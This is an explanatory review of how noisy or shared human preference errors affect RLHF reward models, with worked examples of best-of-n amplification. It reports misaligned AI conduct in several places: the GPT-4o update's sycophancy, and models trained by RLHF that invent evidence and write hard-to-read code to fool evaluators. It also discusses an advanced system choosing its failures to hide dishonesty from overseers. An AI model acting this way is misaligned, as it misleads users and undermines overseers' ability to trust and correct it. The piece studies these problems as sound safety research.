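Agreement varies widely between tasks. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students who compared 300 pairs of chatbot answers agreed almost 80% of the time. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol with four possible labels and gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time.

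Agreement can vary just as much from pair to pair. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because language models disagreed about them. On some pairs all the raters agreed, while on others only 40% of the possible pairings of raters did, as when six raters split three to three. The selection makes the pairs unrepresentative, but the range is hard to reconcile with a single error rate for all pairs.

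Adding raters improves the usual measures of reliability whether or not the raters are right. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in people's ratings reflects differences between the items themselves. For text, the figure was 0.241 with one rater and 0.738 with the average of about nine. If ρ is the figure for one rater, the figure for k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

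Reliability rises towards 1 as the number of raters, k, grows, and would reach 0.97 with 100 raters. If everyone overrates confident wording, that shared tendency counts as agreement and raises ρ. A reliability curve can therefore reach 1 even if the raters are consistently wrong, though it may look like the curve in a levelling-off test.

### Experts and crowdworkers

If crowdworkers miss errors that experts can see, the two groups should disagree in a consistent way. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, allows a partial check, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups gave different labels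 to 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

With only two judges in each group, chance could explain those 9.2%, so they are not enough to show that the crowd shares a mistake. If each of the four judges independently picked the wrong winner on 19% of pairs, unanimous groups would contradict each other about 10% of the time. A second pair of experts would have provided a control. If the two pairs of experts contradicted each other just as often, expertise would not be the reason for the contradictions.

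The disagreements did not strongly favour particular models either. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. A strong crowd preference for one model's style would have moved its win rate further. These results don't rule out shared mistakes about faults that all six models have.

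The Bradley-Terry model predicts that disagreement should shrink as the quality gap grows, but in these data it does not. Jha divided the pairs into three groups by the difference in overall quality between the two models being compared. The expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% for the models furthest apart. Agreement in the persuasion study was similarly flat, at 58%, 52% and 58% for small, medium and large gaps.

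However, both studies measured the gap poorly, which can make a real trend look flatter than it is. A better model sometimes writes the worse of two answers, and in the persuasion study a language model determined the gaps. Jha's three figures also average about 50%, so they must include many pairs on which the experts disagreed with each other and a tie-breaking rule chose their label. The results cast doubt on the Bradley-Terry curve but do not show that most people are wrong about any particular pair.

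### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy (125,334 of 321,600).

The figure comes from Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. The classifier predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. Cleanlab flags the existing label if the classifier favours a different one with more than its usual confidence in that alternative. No person rechecks the answers, and Pan and colleagues describe the flagged labels only as potentially noisy.

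The method matters because their reward models treat each answer without the one it was compared with. The number of labels is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set, which suggests that the classifier had to predict whether a single answer had won or lost. Often the answer alone can't settle this, because a mediocre answer wins against a bad one and loses against a good one.

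Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a perfect judge compares random pairs. An answer of quality 0.3 wins 30% of its comparisons, so the best possible classifier would predict "loser" for it and be wrong 30% of the time. Over all answers, this classifier would disagree with a quarter of the labels. Cleanlab's usual calculation, which sets a higher threshold, would still estimate the noise at about 17%, although the judge made no mistakes. If the classifier could not tell winners from losers, the estimate would be close to 50%.

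The figures for other datasets fit this explanation. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which include scores for individual answers, the estimates are 1.44%, 3.58% and 6.09%. Stanford Human Preferences records which of two answers people preferred, as HH-RLHF does, and its estimate is 47.77%. A classifier that cannot predict Reddit users' choices from one answer would produce nearly the same number, though the users may well be poor judges too.

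Cleanlab can also miss errors. If judges consistently prefer answers with a certain fault, the classifier learns to predict that preference, so its predictions match the wrong labels. The 39% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, and it doesn't measure how many of them most judges would repeat.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same dataset, first compared the human labels with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. On 7.11% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.66%, one to three did. Three annotators then judged 160 pairs again, 40 from each level of agreement. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices.

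Some of the old labels were plainly mistakes. In one conversation, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The original judge preferred an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

The table shows how Yeh and colleagues explained three kinds of problem. The first column covers pairs where no reward model agreed with the old label and the new annotators also rejected it.

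| Explanation | Old label rejected by everyone | Both answers bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original judge | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different standards for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

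Even if the 64% applied to every pair on which no reward model agreed with the label, those clear mistakes would make up only about 4.5% of the dataset. The other groups contain mistakes too, so the total must be higher. But clear mistakes were almost never the reason the new annotators disagreed among themselves.

The pairs with two bad answers do not fit any of the noise models well. The original judges had to choose between, say, two harmful answers, so their choice may have been nearly random, and it isn't clear what a right choice would be.

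The percentages are rough because each group had only 40 pairs. The reward models were also trained on preference data, so they may share some of the judges' mistakes. If all eight models shared an error with the original judge, only the three new annotators could have caught it, and they saw only 40 of the pairs on which the models all agreed with the label.

### Mistakes that judges share

Anyone can answer a question about board games wrongly through carelessness, but agnostic noise becomes a serious problem when most attentive people would make the same mistake. The survey question about the capital of Pennsylvania shows that this can happen with facts. It probably happens with chatbot answers too, because people often have to judge claims they cannot check.

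*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that reward models often put more weight on length, or on agreement with the user, than on factual correctness, largely because annotators lack knowledge or have cognitive biases. This is indirect evidence about the annotators, because a reward model that cannot check facts might learn to use length as a clue to quality even if the annotators judged every pair correctly.

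The position of an item may also influence many judges in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators compared the beauty of images, each annotator chose the image labelled A between 52.8% and 70% of the time. In MultiPref, answer B won 1.78 times as often as answer A. If the better item was equally likely to be in either position, both results would suggest shared errors, favouring A in the first study and B in the second.

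An experiment shows how a shared belief can shift people's judgements. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car to help improve it. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Before the task, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

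People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident in, so guesswork is unlikely to explain the difference.

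This doesn't show that a majority was wrong about any pair. But if a company gave all its annotators the same misleading impression of a system, their answers would shift in the same direction, and hiring more annotators would not correct this.

Methods that weight judges by their reliability can make a shared error worse. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that raters sometimes answer at random, but it estimates each rater's rate of random answers instead of fixing it at 10%. Raters whose choices match the current ranking get more weight. This works well for inattentive raters. But if most raters miss a factual error, the few who notice it look careless and get less weight.

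There may be no clear line between good and bad annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each person's judgements vary within a theme, compared with random answers from the same person. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. This fits poorly with a model in which a fixed share of annotators is nearly perfect and the rest may answer anything.

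### Intransitive choices

One sign of agnostic noise can be detected without knowing the true order. If most judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, then for at least one of these pairs, most judges are wrong, which bounded noise does not allow.

A cycle in one person's answers proves much less. If each answer is wrong independently with probability η, the three comparisons among three items form a cycle with probability η(1 − η). A judge who is wrong 10% of the time would produce cycles in 9% of triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates from 4.7% to 15.3% for different language-model judges. Random errors on fewer than 20% of comparisons could explain even the highest rate.

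The Bradley-Terry model also constrains the sizes of the majorities. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c. The model then requires at least 80% to prefer a to c, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), language models violated this property on every dataset, in ways that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain. These violations do not rule out bounded noise, because all three majorities could still be right if only 60% preferred a to c.

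These results concern language models, so they do not show how often the majority choices of human judges form cycles. Even if such cycles are rare, shared errors could still be common, because judges who always prefer the longer answer produce no cycles.

A cycle in human majorities might not involve a mistake. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes two reasons why a judge's answers may vary. The judge may have one order in mind and sometimes make errors, or may have several orders and use different ones at different times. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests a model of the second kind, in which each choice comes from some consistent order but the order can change.

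The majority preferences of a group can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x and a third rank them z, x, y. Two-thirds then prefer x to y, two-thirds y to z and two-thirds z to x. Each judge is consistent, and the group has no shared ranking that a judge could be wrong about.

### Wrong relative to what?

A label is wrong only relative to some target, and researchers often leave the target unstated, which is a serious objection to measuring noise in preference data at all. If 60% of users like short replies and 40% like long ones, a judge who likes long replies and picks the long one has reported their own preference correctly. The same answer is an error if the target is what most users want, and the pair then has an error rate of 40%.

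The choice of target can determine which noise model applies. If the right answer is defined as whatever most judges would choose, most judges cannot be wrong about any pair, so the harmful kind of agnostic noise is impossible. It can exist only relative to a different target, such as expert opinion, a fact, or what the judges would think if they knew more. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. These disagreements could be crowd errors if the developer wants expert approval, or expert errors if the developer wants to please ordinary users.

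Conflicts can also occur within one person. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model someone who has several priorities for how an automated system should decide. They may want a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare their own family. They may then have no settled answer when the choice is between a thousand strangers and their mother. If they are forced to choose, their answer looks like a firm preference, so choosing differently the next day looks like an error.

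Some priorities concern the system's decisions as a whole. For example, a doctor might want a hospital to treat two districts equally. When comparing two patients, the doctor may choose the less ill one because the hospital has recently favoured the other patient's district. This answer is wrong if judged by severity of illness, but it may be right under the rule the doctor wants. Flanigan and Si prove that a learner cannot detect the most extreme priorities of this kind from any number of separate pairwise comparisons.

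They also show that score-based models such as Bradley-Terry correspond to a special case in which neither problem arises, because each pair can be judged on its own and a single difference in scores summarises all the person's reasons. Their evidence is mostly theoretical, but they use simulated people for the part about indecision. In the simulations, forcing undecided people to choose reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others, while letting them say they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

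The self-driving study raises a different problem with the target. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a long, safe road. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should take the long one. A judge who prefers the cliff road may be right about the clip but still give an answer that the car shouldn't learn from. Dandekar and colleagues argue that a judge whose answers will train the car should consider what the car will be able to do after training.

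In a test with simulated judges and a simulated robot in a small grid with cliffs, judges with accurate beliefs about the robot did not always give the most useful training labels. When half of the robot's moves were random, it did better if the judges knew this (an average return of −7.36) than if they assumed it had perfect control (−8.45). But when a tenth of its moves were random, it did better if the judges assumed perfect control (3.11) than if they knew the truth (1.47).

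Even so, some errors are mistakes rather than differences of value. The judge in the board-games conversation would probably agree, on a second reading, that the winning answer missed the question. Someone who preferred an answer with an invented quotation would probably change their mind if they learned it was invented, while someone who likes short replies would have no reason to. Researchers could therefore separate mistakes from differences of value by telling judges what they may have missed and asking again.

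### Bounded, agnostic or unknown

Bounded noise reasonably describes occasional lapses of attention and the judgements of competent people comparing answers that differ clearly in quality. Near-ties fit Tsybakov noise better, if a small majority still favours the better answer. For questions of taste and pairs of equally bad answers, there may be no error rate to estimate until the developer chooses a target.

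Agnostic noise is most likely on pairs where the worse answer looks better to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, for example because it is long, confident or flattering but contains an error that most judges cannot see. There are good reasons to expect judges to make the same mistakes on these pairs, but the studies above do not measure how common such mistakes are. The disagreements between experts and crowdworkers are consistent with shared mistakes on anywhere from none to several per cent of pairs.

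An experiment could narrow this down without a very large budget. Researchers could take 200 pairs in which one answer contains a known factual error, and make the false answer the longer or more confident one in half of them. With 25 judges per pair, this would take 5,000 judgements, about three times as many as the attorneys made. If three-quarters of people would choose the false answer in some pair, a panel of 25 would have a wrong majority 99.7% of the time. Researchers could then point out the errors and repeat the questions to see how many of the judges had really preferred the false answer.

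## Trained and deployed systems: when optimisation finds the misjudged pairs

Most judges may be wrong about only a few per cent of the pairs in a preference dataset. But the dataset contains answers the system gave before training, and training changes its answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the trained system will give more answers of that kind, so a mistake that was rare in the data can become common in use.

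### How selection multiplies an error

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is one of the n, so selection multiplies its probability by at most n. If π_ref is the original model and π is the model with selection, then

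π(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y) for every answer y

Adding this up over all the answers of some kind B gives

π(B) ≤ n · π_ref(B)

So if B is the kind of answer that judges get wrong, its share can rise by up to a factor of n.

Suppose 1% of answers contain an invented quotation. These answers are worse than the others, but judges always prefer them, and judge every other pair correctly. The judges are then wrong on about 2% of random pairs, since either answer could be the one with the quotation. A reward model that has learned their preference gives these answers its highest scores. The highest-scoring of n sampled answers therefore contains an invented quotation with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

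| Answers sampled (n) | Upper limit on the share with invented quotations | Actual share of winners with invented quotations | Judges' error rate on new pairs of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 16 | 16% | 15% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 46% |

If the developer asks the same judges to compare pairs of winning answers, their total error rate rises from 2% to 46% (last column), although they judge each kind of pair as before.

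Selection can still be worthwhile. If the quality of the other answers follows a bell curve, best-of-16 lowers average quality only if an answer with an invented quotation is about 11 standard deviations worse than an average answer. For best-of-100 the threshold is about 1.5, so quality can rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as one of four possible patterns, along with steady improvement, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

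Independent random errors don't favour any particular kind of answer. Suppose the reward model's score is each answer's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as quality. Best-of-16 then raises average quality by about 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for perfect scores. But a turn of phrase that is unrelated to quality and appears in 1% of answers will appear in about 1% of winners, whether each winner is chosen from 16 answers or 100.

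Reinforcement learning can concentrate answers even more. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, as in DPO. If all scores lie within a range R, the factor n is at most e^(R/β). When answers with invented quotations score 3 points above everything else, their share rises from 1% to 17% with β = 1, and to 80% with β = 0.5.

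Instead of limiting this factor, developers often limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives best-of-16 a divergence of about 1.8. Another policy with the same divergence could produce invented quotations in up to 55% of answers.

A test before training may give no warning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, two with probability 49% each and one with 2%. Over the original outputs, the reward rises with true acceptability on average, but the rare output gets the highest reward, mainly because of a spurious feature. By the formula above, the rare output becomes more likely than a common one once its reward exceeds that output's by about 3.2β.

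### Reward hacking without shared mistakes

When optimisation keeps raising the reward model's score but true quality stops improving or falls, researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimisation. Mistakes that human judges share are only one possible cause.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its choices. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold reward, so none was wrong. The gold reward fell because the trained reward models had not learned the gold model's scores perfectly.

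*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes another way this can happen. It treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 67% of the time. But in a sample of 100 answers, the best correct one scores about 3.2 on average and the best incorrect one about 4.5. The incorrect answers' scores could be this spread out because the reward model has seen too few incorrect answers to score them consistently, even if the judges made no mistakes.

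Random label noise can also contribute. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and co-authors with 25% noisy labels, in which best-of-n performance got worse once n exceeded 16.

Aouad and colleagues work out how much limited data can restrict the gain from optimisation. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The learner has M comparisons, any one response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from the original. The average gain in true reward is then at most

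s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt. The learner has no data on other responses, so it can do no better than choose the best suitable response among those compared. With p = 1%, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2.

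The same upper limit holds when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise. Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can get within a constant factor of it by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses once and ranking the responses by their wins. More noise lowers the constant but doesn't change how the gain grows with M and K.

In their proof, each response's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy, the average score of the chosen responses then equals their average true reward. Optimising harder against these scores eventually stops helping, but it does no harm. The calculation is correct only if the judges' errors follow the assumed model, and they would not if most judges overrated invented quotations.

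Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain grew roughly as √log M, even when Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although with the smallest reward model the noisy results fitted log M just as well. They measured the gain at the best n for each reward model, so these fits don't show how much quality falls when n is too large. The noise was random, so the experiments didn't include the kind of mistakes that human judges might share. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

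### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and gave its view of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. An earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

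*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this could happen in general. It shows that best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to U^(n−1), where U is the share of answers that score lower. With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median answer almost disappears. Sycophancy therefore increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest scores, even if they are not much more common among good scores overall. The paper finds that the condition for amplification holds for a nontrivial share of prompts in benchmark datasets.

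The GPT-4o case fits this explanation, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says that the changes, which also concerned memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. Neither statement includes results from training the model without the thumbs signal. The relative weight of the signals may also have mattered more than any mistake in the ratings, since OpenAI says that user feedback is often useful. A thumbs-up for flattery is a mistake only if the target is what serves users in the long run rather than what they enjoy.

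OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Such user trials rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a preference for agreement among users would have improved the model's test results as well as its training reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that if the test comparisons come from the same population of raters as the training data, the test cannot reveal a bias that those raters share. The paper also points out that companies probably combine several reward models and training objectives, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to one of them.

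### Do trained models mislead their evaluators?

A more direct test is to measure people's errors before and after a model's training, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

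Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments about such texts, and the other used a general reward model fitted to votes from LM Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
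|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

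The error rate of 58.5% is evidence against bounded noise, because it is worse than guessing between two answers. Under bounded noise, evaluators are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so their expected error rate is below one half. Unless the result was due to chance, which is unlikely with 250 questions, the evaluators must have been more likely to be wrong than right on some questions.

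In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the original training setup was unrealistic. They found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the text, and that the language model saw only the beginning. In their check, GPT-4o judged this too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The language model therefore could rarely identify the right answer, and the reward models could reward only arguments that sounded plausible.

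They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer language model and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they withheld text again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

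In a reply published with the criticism, Wen's team said they had withheld the text on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that many training systems cut long inputs short and that flaws in the reward were part of the design.

The criticism does not change the finding that people misjudged the trained models' outputs more often than before, while spending about as much time on them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' errors misled people far less often. This supports the view that the flawed rewards were responsible.

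But the flaws need not have come from mistakes in human comparisons. In the reading task, a reward model that could not see the text would have to judge an argument by how it sounds, even if every human label was right. In the programming task, the reward used no human labels. Reward-model misfit therefore better explains what the models learned, while the evaluators' shared weaknesses explain why it convinced them.

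In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and secretly swapped some of their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, when half of the labels were corrupted, best-of-n did no better than picking an answer at random, while the reward model's score kept rising with n.

The first result shows that people may not reliably remember or defend their own choices, but not that different people make the same mistake. The second result can also occur without a shared mistake, because reversing a random half of the labels removes all the information in them. The rising score is also expected, since best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring answer and a larger sample gives it more answers to choose from.

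In none of these cases did researchers trace a shared mistake all the way from the comparisons to the trained system. They could do this by training the same model twice, once on the original labels and once after experts had corrected the labels on one kind of pair suspected of being misjudged. If the kind of answer the judges had wrongly preferred became common only after training on the original labels, their mistake would be the likely cause.

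### Failures that a system could choose

So far, selection has increased the number of misjudged answers without any system identifying which ones they are. Learning theory usually guarantees that a system behaves correctly on a share 1 − ε of cases, and it treats the rest as randomly distributed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is concerned about the worse possibility that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to control which cases those are.

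Suppose a system answers 99.9% of questions honestly. If its failures are random, there is a 0.1% chance that it is dishonest about whether a particular plan is safe. A system that can choose its failures might be dishonest about that question every time and still answer 99.9% of questions honestly. UK AISI describes this as the worst case for safety, but does not claim to have observed it.

Optimisation could push in the same direction without any such choice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an obvious mistake and another 5% a subtle one. If reviewers notice 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes the ones they notice, the share of outputs with a mistake falls from 10% to 5%, but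 the proportion of mistakes that are subtle rises from half to 90%.

UK AISI's main interest is in debate, a method in which AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes something similar to agnostic noise, that people are wrong on at most a share ν of questions and nobody knows which. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob can replace the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a share ν of the total. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on a small set of answers that could all be wrong.

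This protection depends on how we count the questions. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive but on most of the unusual questions that trained debaters ask them. A developer can see which questions the debaters ask, but still has to find out how often people get them wrong.

Measuring errors on just one of these sets of questions can be misleading. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem for a judge model that scores outputs. If the judge overrates rare outputs, the error appears in samples from the optimised model but not in samples from the original model. If the judge underrates typical outputs, the error appears only in the original model's samples. The paper's method, envelope sampling, gives more weight to outputs that the optimised model treats as rare, and it detects the error in both cases. It needs correct labels for those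 outputs, so it can repair a faulty reward model but won't reveal a mistake that the labellers share.

Readers of UK AISI's proposal objected that nobody can measure ν on questions without an independent right answer. One reply suggested getting better answers to some questions from teams of experts with more time. Another suggested raising ν until the system stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. This would keep the system useful, but it wouldn't show that people's true error rate is below the chosen ν.

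The second objection was that the questions relevant to any one debate may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could replace every relevant answer. Alice would then lose even when the statement is true and the human answers are correct, so the method could reject many true statements. This requires Bob to choose which answers to replace after seeing what the debate is about, as he does in the more detailed version of the protocol.

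The Alignment Project, an international research fund of more than £15 million, lists further questions about systematic human error. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool the judgements of several people, let raters discuss their answers or give them more time.

Existing evidence suggests partial answers to some of these questions. Confidence may be a poor guide, because in the reading task of Wen and colleagues, training the model led evaluators to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence. Pooling judgements removes independent errors, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda says that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, and so asks whether a debate protocol could block questions that exploit them. Giving judges more time looks promising when the evidence is available, since the correct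 answers in the reading task came from people who had no time limit.

The Alignment Project also asks whether weaker AI systems could help raters, and whether people would ignore their advice or rely on it too much. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of helping evaluators had appeared to succeed. They conclude that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.
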